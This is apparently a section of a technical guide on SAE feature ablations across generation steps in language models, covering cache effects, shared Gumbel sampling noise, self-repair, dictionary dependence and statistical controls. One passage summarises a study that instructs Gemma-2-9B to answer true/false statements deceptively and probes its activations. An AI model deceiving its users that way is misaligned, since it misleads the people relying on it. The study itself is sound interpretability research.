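The experimenter can save space by storing a much smaller vector, δ, in place of each Δ. δ is the change in the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix W, so Δ = Wδ before the cap that Gemma-2 applies to its final logits. The experimenter can then compute the similarity between two effects from their δ vectors and the matrix WᵀW, which has to be computed only once.

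### Choosing when to ablate

Each ablation so far has lasted one step. Ablations with other timings test different things, and the same feature can look essential with one timing and irrelevant with another.

| Timing | Where the feature is off | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | At every prompt position, during step 1 | Whether the answer depends on what the feature contributed while the model processed the prompt |
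| One step | At the position that step s processes | What the feature contributes at step s |
| Sustained | At every step from s onward | Whether the answer needs the feature from that point on |
| Every step but one | At every step except s | Whether the feature's activity at step s is enough by itself |

Ablating a feature only at prompt positions combines an immediate effect on the first generated token with effects on later tokens through the cache. Leaving the last prompt position unablated removes only part of the immediate effect, because that position still attends to the earlier positions changed by the ablation.

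In the earlier example, an English request asks for an answer in French, and a feature for French is active throughout. The invented figures below give the share of freely generated answers that are in French.

| Ablation | Answers in French |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Step 1 only | 90% |
| Step 6 only | 97% |
| Every step | 40% |
| Every step but step 1 | 95% |

Removing the feature at every step has a much larger effect than removing it at a single step. Leaving it intact at step 1 prevents nearly all of the loss, presumably because an answer that begins in French tends to continue in French. But 90% of answers are still in French when the feature is removed only at step 1. The model can therefore get the language from either the start of the answer or the feature's activity at later steps.

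For the last two timings, the experimenter has to decide whether to ablate the feature at earlier prompt positions too. If it is active there and left alone, later steps may read its contribution from the cache, and a sustained ablation would then underestimate how much the model depends on the feature. For the every-step ablations above, we assume the feature is off at those earlier positions too.

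### Separating the cache from the new text

An ablation at step s can change later steps through the key-value cache or through the token the model writes. A two-by-two design separates these routes. The experimenter either forces the original tokens, including the one at step s, or lets the model write its own. Just before step s + 1, the experimenter either keeps the altered keys and values or overwrites them with those from the untouched run.

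| | Clean cache restored | Altered cache kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens forced | No later effect | Cache route alone |
| Model writes its own tokens | Token route alone | Both routes |

The top-left cell is a check on the code. Its text and cache are the same as in the untouched run, so every later prediction must match that run's. If one doesn't, the experimenter has probably missed some of the altered keys and values.

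In the bottom-left cell, an unablated model continues from a token that the ablated model chose. The changed text gives later positions different keys and values, and these differences are part of the token route's effect. The experimenter should restore only the keys and values that the ablation itself altered.

The two rows produce different kinds of result. Forced tokens keep the text fixed, so only the predictions can change. When the model chooses its own tokens, the predictions are soon about different sentences, and the experimenter has to compare the text instead. To compare all four cells on one scale, it is better to force only the token at step s and let the model write the rest. That token is either the original or the ablated model's choice, the cache is either clean or altered, and each combination produces a finished answer.

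For instance, suppose the outcome is the share of couplets that end in the rhyme the model originally used. These invented figures cover only runs in which the ablation changed the token at step s:

| | Clean cache | Altered cache |
|---|---|---|
| Original token at step s | 80% | 50% |
| Ablated model's token at step s | 70% | 30% |

Changing the cache alone lowers the share by 30 percentage points, and changing the token alone lowers it by 10. Changing both lowers it by 50, 10 more than the sum of the separate effects, possibly because the original token helps the model recover the rhyme when the cache no longer contains it. In runs where the ablation leaves the token unchanged, the two rows are identical and only the cache can affect the share.

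A sustained ablation complicates the design because it continues at later steps and keeps altering new cache entries. To restore the cache, the experimenter must recompute clean keys and values for the current text before every step. If the text is also fixed, the remaining effect at each step reflects only the feature's role at that step.

### Sharing the sampling noise

When tokens are sampled, two runs of the same unmodified model will usually produce different answers, so a difference between an unmodified and an ablated answer may have nothing to do with the ablation. Always taking the most likely token avoids this problem, but it tests only one answer per prompt, and that answer can depend on a tiny difference in probability between two tokens.

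Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solve the problem by using the same randomness in both runs. They rely on a standard way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. At step t, every token v in the vocabulary has a logit ℓₜ(v), and the software adds an independent random number gₜ(v) to it. The token with the highest total wins:

yₜ = argmaxᵥ [ℓₜ(v) + gₜ(v)]

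If each gₜ(v) is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, this picks tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities. Each gₜ(v) can be computed as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The ablated run uses its own logits ℓ′ with the same gₜ(v).

Suppose "Okay" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "First" has a logit of 1.6 and noise of 0.5. The sampler picks "Okay" because its total is 2.3 and the total for "First" is 2.1. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Okay" by 0.1, its total falls to 2.2 and the sampler still picks it. If the ablation lowers the logit by 0.5, the total falls to 1.8 and the sampler picks "First". In general, the choice can switch from one token to another only if the ablation raises the second token's logit relative to the first's.

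Sharing the noise removes many differences that the ablation didn't cause. In the earlier example, where an ablation moved 20 percentage points of probability from "Okay" (originally 60%) to "First" (originally 40%), the first tokens of two independent runs differ 52% of the time. With shared noise they differ 20% of the time, which equals the shift in probability. If the ablation has no effect, independent runs still differ 48% of the time, and runs with shared noise never differ.

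Setting the same random seed does not always keep the sampling in two runs matched. Many samplers draw one random number per step and use it to find a place in a list of cumulative probabilities, so a change to one token's probability can shift the boundaries of unrelated tokens. Two runs can also easily fall out of sync if they use the random numbers in a different order. Deriving a separate seed from each prompt and step keeps the runs in sync and avoids storing 256,000 random numbers per step.

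The same approach works with other sampling settings. The experimenter divides the logits by the temperature, or gives excluded tokens a very low logit, before adding the noise. Each run should apply these rules to its own logits.

If an answer already exists and nobody kept its noise, the experimenter can draw noise that would have produced it. At each step, Ravfogel and colleagues:

1. draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution centred on log Σᵥ exp ℓₜ(v), and assign it to the token in the text
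2. draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its logit, cut off so that it can't exceed the winning total
3. subtract each token's logit from its total to recover its noise

Many different noise draws are consistent with the same text, so the procedure is worth repeating several times. If the ablated answer runs longer than the original, the additional steps use fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to generate altered versions of student writing, includes a variant that doesn't need the sum in the first step, though the sum is easy to compute with access to all the logits.

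Shared noise helps much less once the two texts diverge, because the noise for step 7 then applies to different sentences. The Gumbel method is also one of several ways to produce the same probabilities, and another could pair the answers differently. A claim that this particular answer would have ended in "habit" without the feature therefore depends on the method, but the average effect over many draws doesn't, because every method samples each run from the correct distribution.

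### Scoring the whole answer

Ravfogel and colleagues sampled continuations of up to 25 tokens from the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated a counterpart to each from a modified model with the same sampling noise. They compared the two texts using normalised edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other and adjusts for length. Even the most precise method they tested, which edits a single stored fact, produced edit distances of about 10% to 15% on this unrelated text. They note that small differences in token choice build up quickly.

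Edit distance doesn't show whether the answer changed in the way that matters, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse its meaning, while a large one can leave the relevant claim intact. In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and generated counterparts of 75 sentences that mentioned the Louvre and Paris. Of these, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris, although other parts of the sentences often changed too.

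An ablation study should use a score that fits the behaviour, such as whether the sum is correct, whether the line rhymes or how many tokens the answer has. Any person or model judging the answers shouldn't know which run produced each one. It also helps to record the first step at which the texts differ, because the two runs have the same text and the same noise up to that point.

Random feature sets need the same procedure and the same noise as the selected sets. If removing random features changes 30% of answers and removing the selected set changes 35%, most of the changes have little to do with what the selected features represent.

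### Deciding in advance what would refute a change

With several steps, sets, timings and scores, some comparison will almost always look like a change of role. The experimenter should therefore write down the claim, the measure and the result that would count against the claim before running the test half.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The feature's activation changes | It is active equally often and equally strongly at both steps |
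| The size of its effect changes | Where it is active, removing it does the same damage at both steps, allowing for how easily other features move each prediction |
| It promotes different tokens | Its effects are as similar between steps as within them |
| Different features matter at different steps | Sets chosen at different steps do equal damage within each column |

Calling two causal roles "the same" requires a margin, because two measurements are never exactly equal. Suppose the experimenter decides that a contrast D below 0.5 nats is too small to matter. If D varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, 100 test prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3 nats. The estimate of 1.4 nats for sets 2 and 3 then has an interval from 1.1 to 1.7, which supports a difference in timing because it lies entirely above the margin. The estimate of 0.1 nats in the table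 of stable roles has an interval from −0.2 to 0.4. This is entirely below the margin, so it refutes the claimed change.

An interval from −0.2 to 0.9 would be too wide to show whether the feature's role changed, so the experimenter would need more prompts. The fact that the interval includes zero is not evidence that the role is stable. The experimenter should also compute the intervals by resampling whole groups of related prompts, since ten versions of one template provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

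### The closest published test

No published study appears to have run the full design, which involves choosing feature sets separately at successive generation steps, ablating every set at every step on new prompts, and comparing the results.

Nainani and colleagues come closest to a stepwise ablation, using a pipeline that distinguishes planning from improvisation in Gemma-2-2B. They take the features that contribute to the prediction of the current token and group those that promote the same later word. An average group has about 50 features. They then steer against a whole group while the model predicts the current token, and let the model rewrite the rest. If the group meets their criteria for planning, they search backwards for the earliest point at which it does. They also test features immediately before the later word.

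The study therefore intervenes at different points in an answer and finds that the timing matters. On 60 Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve, the pipeline classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly classify the other 36. When the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits, for example, features for "sort" were already active before it wrote "digits". Steering against them made it write "max" instead, and the program failed.

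This doesn't test whether roles change, for several reasons. The intervention subtracts a large multiple of each feature's direction, sometimes enough to make the output nonsensical, whereas an ablation would remove only the feature's actual contribution. The model also rewrites the text freely, so effects through the cache aren't separated from effects through the generated tokens. The study doesn't tabulate the effect of every group at every position. Finally, the pipeline counts a feature as a planning feature only if it changes the current token, so it excludes features that affect only later tokens.

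An experimenter could extend the study by holding the original program fixed and zeroing each group, early and late, at each of the two points. The results would fill in a two-by-two version of the table of sets and steps. The released code and the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B already provide most of what this requires.

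## Errors that look like a change of role

Even a careful stepwise ablation can make a feature's role appear to change when it hasn't. Often the two steps being compared differ in something other than the feature, such as how certain the next token is or how many other features carry the same information. In other cases, the apparent change comes from the search for features or from the SAE.

### Different features for the same mechanism

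Noise can make the sets chosen at steps 1 and 3 differ even if the model works the same way at both. Circuit searches have a similar problem.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the same copying task as Hoang and colleagues and varied only how common the copied words were, using four frequency bands and a control condition with words sampled according to their frequency. For each model and condition, they ran three searches with ACDC, which gave 75 circuits in total. ACDC is an automated method that tests the connections between components by removing them one at a time, and keeps those that matter to the output.

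The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were systematically larger. But connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues suggest that many connections can replace one another, so small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

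Their tests could also detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same search and transfer tests found this difference.

The study shows that low overlap is weak evidence of a change of role. It doesn't show that individual features keep their roles during generation, because it compares connections between whole components. An experimenter should repeat the selection at the same step on different prompts to see how much overlap to expect. If two selections at step 1 share 8 of their 20 features, and selections at steps 1 and 3 share 7, most of the difference between steps is probably noise. Testing every set at every step then shows whether the sets are interchangeable.

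That test can also miss a real change of role if the sets are too large. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Similarly, if removing any of the sets is enough to ruin the prediction, they will all look interchangeable. A positive control also helps here, such as an answer that consists of a French word followed by the result of a sum. If sets chosen at those two steps still look interchangeable, the test is too weak to detect a change of role.

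### Results that depend on the dictionary

An apparent change of role may also be specific to one SAE. When Cho and colleagues deleted features for single words in Gemma-3-1B, 91% of the words stayed within twice their former rank with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, compared with 68% with BatchTopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were much closer, at 71% and 68%. Almost every word recovered in their full-depth results for LlamaScope, but those results come from different base models, so the SAE's influence can't be separated from the model's.

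A less obvious problem is choosing the token at which to measure a feature's effect. Many researchers ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, but Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time. Each numbered feature therefore began with the same direction in all six. On Gemma-2-2B, two of these SAEs agreed on a feature's most active token only 13.9% of the time.

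When each SAE was tested at its own preferred tokens, disagreement between SAEs about the same feature accounted for 7.6% of the variance in effects on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. Testing all the SAEs at the same tokens reduced this to 0.0% and 2.4%. On Gemma-3-1B, a second rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3%, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain. Released SAEs also differ in their preferred tokens. Among six Gemma Scope SAEs, no pair agreed on the token for more than 48% of matched features.

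A feature for French might be most active at generation step 2 in one SAE and step 9 in another. An experimenter who measured each at its own peak would be comparing two different predictions. The experimenter should choose the steps first and use the same ones for every feature and SAE.

The choice of positions used to select features can also make a feature's role seem to change. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a probe that reads one position misses the whole effect of an ablation that changes only other positions. The study's probe read only the final position, where some of the features never fired. A feature that acts through earlier prompt positions could therefore be missing from the list for step 1 and seem to become relevant later.

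Retraining an SAE with a new random seed can change the result. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that the spread between seeds was larger than the causal effect, although all 15 SAEs it tested beat a random direction of equal size. That model processes astronomical data instead of text, but with language models it is just as useful to repeat the ablations with a second SAE before attributing the change to the model.

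### Copies of the same information

Removing a feature has little effect if the model can get the same information elsewhere. If more copies of that information become available as the model generates its answer, removing any one copy will have less effect, even if the feature contributes as much as before.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B a prompt with five examples of a task followed by a new input, and replaced some of the model's activations with averages from prompts for another task. Replacing the activation at a single position did not make the model perform the other task at any of the 28 layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they zeroed the activation at the last token of the examples or replaced it with random values.

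But replacing the activations at every position in the examples, at layer 8, made a model that should have repeated a word put it in capitals instead in 96% of 50 cases. This pair of tasks was favourable, as the average over 56 pairs was 16.7% and only seven pairs reached 50%. The average was low mostly because the replacement worked only when the two tasks had similarly structured answers. For the pairs where it worked, testing one position at a time would have missed the effect completely.

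Generated tokens can provide copies too. For example, a French answer adds more French text at every step. To check for this, an experimenter can remove the feature at one position, then at two, four and finally all the positions where it is active. When Cheng and Zhang varied the number of output tokens they replaced, they found a sharp threshold. Replacing one to three had no effect, replacing ten gave 10% transfer, and replacing all of them gave 90% on average. A similar jump in an ablation study would suggest that the feature mattered all along.

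High accuracy after an ablation is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on layer 9 and removed 15 features that respond when particular names are the answer. The model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways.

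However, accuracy was already 98.4% after removing one feature. The ten most selective features each respond to a different name, so most of the set probably had little effect on any given answer. The average lead of the right name over the wrong one fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, too small a change to reverse many answers. The features are clearly not necessary for this task, but accuracy alone can't show how much of the remaining performance comes from backups.

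The study's second experiment is more relevant to comparisons between steps. Munigety reworded the prompts so that they ended, for example, "it was John who handed a drink to". The name features were nearly as active as before, but removing a feature on prompts for its own name had a smaller effect, which fell on average from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the "Sid" feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The SAE was trained only on the original wording, so it may have fitted the new prompts less well.

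Any two steps of an answer have different preceding text, which can itself change a feature's effect. If the effect halves between steps 1 and 5, the experimenter should check whether rewording the prompt changes it just as much at step 1. If it does, the halving may have nothing to do with how far the answer has progressed.

### Compensation by later layers

Other components can also hide a feature's effect by compensating for its removal within the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families also compensated when single attention heads were ablated. This self-repair was generally incomplete and varied considerably between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting. Part of it came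 from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part from small sets of neurons.

If later layers compensate for an ablation by different amounts at different steps, the feature could easily look as if it had changed role. Suppose a feature adds 1 logit to the right token at steps 1 and 5, but when it is ablated, later layers make up for 0.2 logits of the loss at step 1 and 0.8 at step 5. The measured effects are then 0.8 and 0.2. The model depends less on the feature at step 5, so in that sense its causal role has shrunk, but the feature itself still adds 1 logit and only the later layers' response has changed. An experimenter can separate the feature's own contribution from that response by repeating the ablation with later components held at their original values, and can report both results.

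*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding the components that compensate when others are removed. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the right name in sentences like Munigety's. Removing all three changes the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

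Gong and colleagues ablate every other head twice, once with the three main heads intact and once with them removed. The heads whose effect grows most when the main heads are removed are the likely backups. Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The same comparison would work for features and would take two ablations per candidate. If a feature's effect disappears at step 5 but returns when its backups are also removed, the model had a substitute at that step.

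Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some neurons always oppose a particular signal, in proportion to its strength. An ablation that removes the signal also removes this opposition, so it harms the answer less than expected. They dispute the explanation that components switch on in response to the ablation.

To test this, they varied the strength of the main signal in steps in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 candidate directions in later parts of the models, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Their responses were nearly linear within the normal range, and lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the effects at two others reasonably well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence that the neurons they studied respond gradually, though it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

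*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests a more complicated account, in which the backup heads respond to changes that reach them indirectly. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew, while other heads largely stopped suppressing copied tokens. Blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not produce the same response. Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect can hide a large contribution and an equally large opposing one.

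### Damage that looks like a role

An ablation can change an answer simply because it disrupts the model. If later steps are easier to disrupt, any feature will seem to matter more there.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a linear probe (a simple classifier) to detect from its activations whether each statement was true. They then compared two lists of SAE features: those most closely aligned with the probe and those with the largest gradients for the model's answer. Finally, they removed features on both lists, features only on the probe's list, or random features.

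In the main comparison, removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers and removing 54 changed 27%, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because removing the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answers the other way. When features were chosen using half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was therefore much smaller than in the main comparison.

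To check for general damage, Tiwari and colleagues measured coherence, which they defined as the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False", and found that it stayed at 100%. The shared ablation removed only 5.7% of the residual stream's norm on average and produced a KL divergence of just 0.11 nats. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe removed 13.9% of the norm but changed fewer answers, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the result.

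Coherence in this sense is easy to achieve, since a model that answered "False" to every statement would also score 100%. In a test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". The team concludes that the features provide evidence for "True", but features that merely promote the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

A long answer can start well and become repetitive fifty tokens later, so it needs more checks:

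- How probable the text is according to the untouched model, along with the share of repeated phrases. Repetitive text can be highly probable, so the first measure isn't enough alone.
- Whether the answer follows the required format and ends normally.
- Performance on an unrelated task with the same features removed at the same steps.

The experimenter should calculate the first measure separately for early and late parts of the answer, because damage can build up. They should also run every check on random sets of features that resemble the selected ones in the ways most likely to affect the result.

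| What the random set matches | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Activation at the step tested | The selected features were simply more active |
| Norm of the vector removed | The selected set was a larger intervention |
| The property used for selection | The selection rule favoured features with large effects of any kind |
| Damage to the answer | Any equally harmful ablation would have the same consequence |

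The most demanding of these controls compares the real group with random groups that cause similar damage when removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 closest to the real group in damage, change to the output and depth in the model. Removing these groups did not reveal the known backups (the average score was 0.40), so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. Experimenters could use the same control to test whether a feature set's apparent effect on later steps is specific to those features.

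### Steps with different levels of certainty

An ablation can have the same effect on the logits at two steps but very different effects on the probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at each step, and removing a feature lowers the first token's logit by 1 relative to the second's. If each token had a probability of 50% before the ablation, the KL divergence is 0.120 nats. If the first token had a probability of 99%, the KL divergence is 0.007 nats. The feature seems to matter 17 times as much at the step where the tokens were equally likely, although its effect on the logits is the same at both.

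Counting changed answers has the same weakness. In the truth-probe study, removing shared features changed no answers in two of twelve statement categories. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's original preference in those categories may have been too strong for a small ablation to reverse.

Weighting the logit changes by probability doesn't solve this problem. Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as

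E = Σᵥ p(v) [δ(v) − δ̄]²

where δ(v) is the change in token v's logit, p(v) is its probability in the untouched model, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is useful for comparing two ablations at the same step, because both use the same weights. But for small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence, so it also shrinks when the model is nearly certain. In the two-token example, it is 0.25 at the uncertain step and 0.01 at the certain one.

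To compare different steps, the experimenter should report changes in logits and check how much other sets of features affect the same predictions. It also helps to repeat the comparison using only pairs of steps where the unmodified model gives its top token a similar probability. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the tokens.

### Ablations of unequal size

Setting a feature to zero can be a much larger intervention at one step than at another, simply because the feature is more active there. For small interventions, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the amount removed, so zeroing a feature with an activation of 6 will produce about four times the divergence of zeroing the same feature at 3, even if the model responds to it in the same way.

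Noël recommends dividing each effect by the norm of the vector removed, which can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison, the rarest features of a trained SAE had smaller effects than equally rare features of a randomised SAE (a ratio of 0.68), but larger effects per unit of norm (1.69). In the example with activations of 3 and 6, however, dividing by the norm would still leave a twofold difference. It is safer to subtract the same amount at both steps, such as 3 units, and report this alongside the full ablation.

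Even equal amounts may not be equally normal for the model. Ahmad and colleagues compare each activation with its value on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer. If these activations are a and a′, replacing a with v corresponds to a dose of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 when the activation is unchanged and −1 when it takes the value from the matched prompt. Suppose a feature's activation on the original prompt is 8 at both steps, while on the matched prompt it is 0 at step 1 and 6 at step 5. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −1 at step 1 but −7 at step 5, far outside the range between the prompts. In experiments, responses stopped being linear in the dose beyond −1, so an effect measured at −7 is a poor guide to what the feature normally does.

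An experimenter can avoid such extremes by using the activation from the matched prompt at both steps. If no matched prompt is suitable, the experimenter can remove a quarter, half and all of the activation to see whether the effect changes smoothly.

With a sustained ablation, the model can also drift further from its normal state at every step. By step 50, an ablation that began at step 1 has altered 49 earlier positions in the cache and may have changed the text. Suppose ablating the selected features lowers the original tokens' log-probabilities by 0.5 nats at step 1, 0.9 at step 10 and 1.7 at step 50, while ablating matched random features lowers them by 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3 nats. The difference is 0.4 nats at all three steps, so the more than threefold increase in the selected features' effect is not evidence that they became more important.

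We can detect when activations leave their normal range by comparing the residual stream's norm and the SAE's reconstruction error with those of an untouched run. Ablating the feature only at step 50, with the original text and cache, then shows its role at that step without the damage accumulated over earlier steps.

### Many comparisons

A study of 1,000 features at three steps involves 3,000 comparisons between pairs of steps. If no feature changes its role, a 5% significance threshold will still produce about 150 apparent changes. Choosing features on separate prompts doesn't solve this if the researcher then tests all of them and reports only the most striking results.

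Cho and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for making 208 tests. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its place in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. With 3,000 tests, for example, the threshold for the 60th smallest p-value would be 0.001. The method keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant ones at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related. No more than about nine of the 178 significant results should therefore be false.

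The correction for multiple testing has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including layers, steps and measures they left out of the paper. Even then, a significant result may not hold on more data. Noël withdrew five claims while studying SAEs. Every proposed mechanism that held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384, although each result had been significant and had replicated across subsets. Researchers should therefore test a claim about a change of role on a larger set of new prompts.

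### A checklist for a reported change of role

| Question | What a "no" would mean |
|---|---|
| Do sets chosen at the same step overlap more than sets chosen at different steps? | Selection noise may explain the different features |
| Does each set have a larger effect at its own step than the other sets do there? | The sets may be interchangeable |
| Does the result hold with a second SAE at the same steps? | The claim applies only to the first SAE |
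| Does the effect stay small when likely copies and backups are removed too? | The feature may still contribute, with substitutes hiding its loss |
| Do matched random features fail to produce the same pattern? | General damage may explain it |
| Does the difference remain between steps with similarly certain tokens? | Some tokens may simply be easier to change |
| Is the intervention of similar size, and within the normal range, at both steps? | The ablations are not comparable |
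| Does the result hold on new prompts after correction for every comparison? | It may be due to chance |
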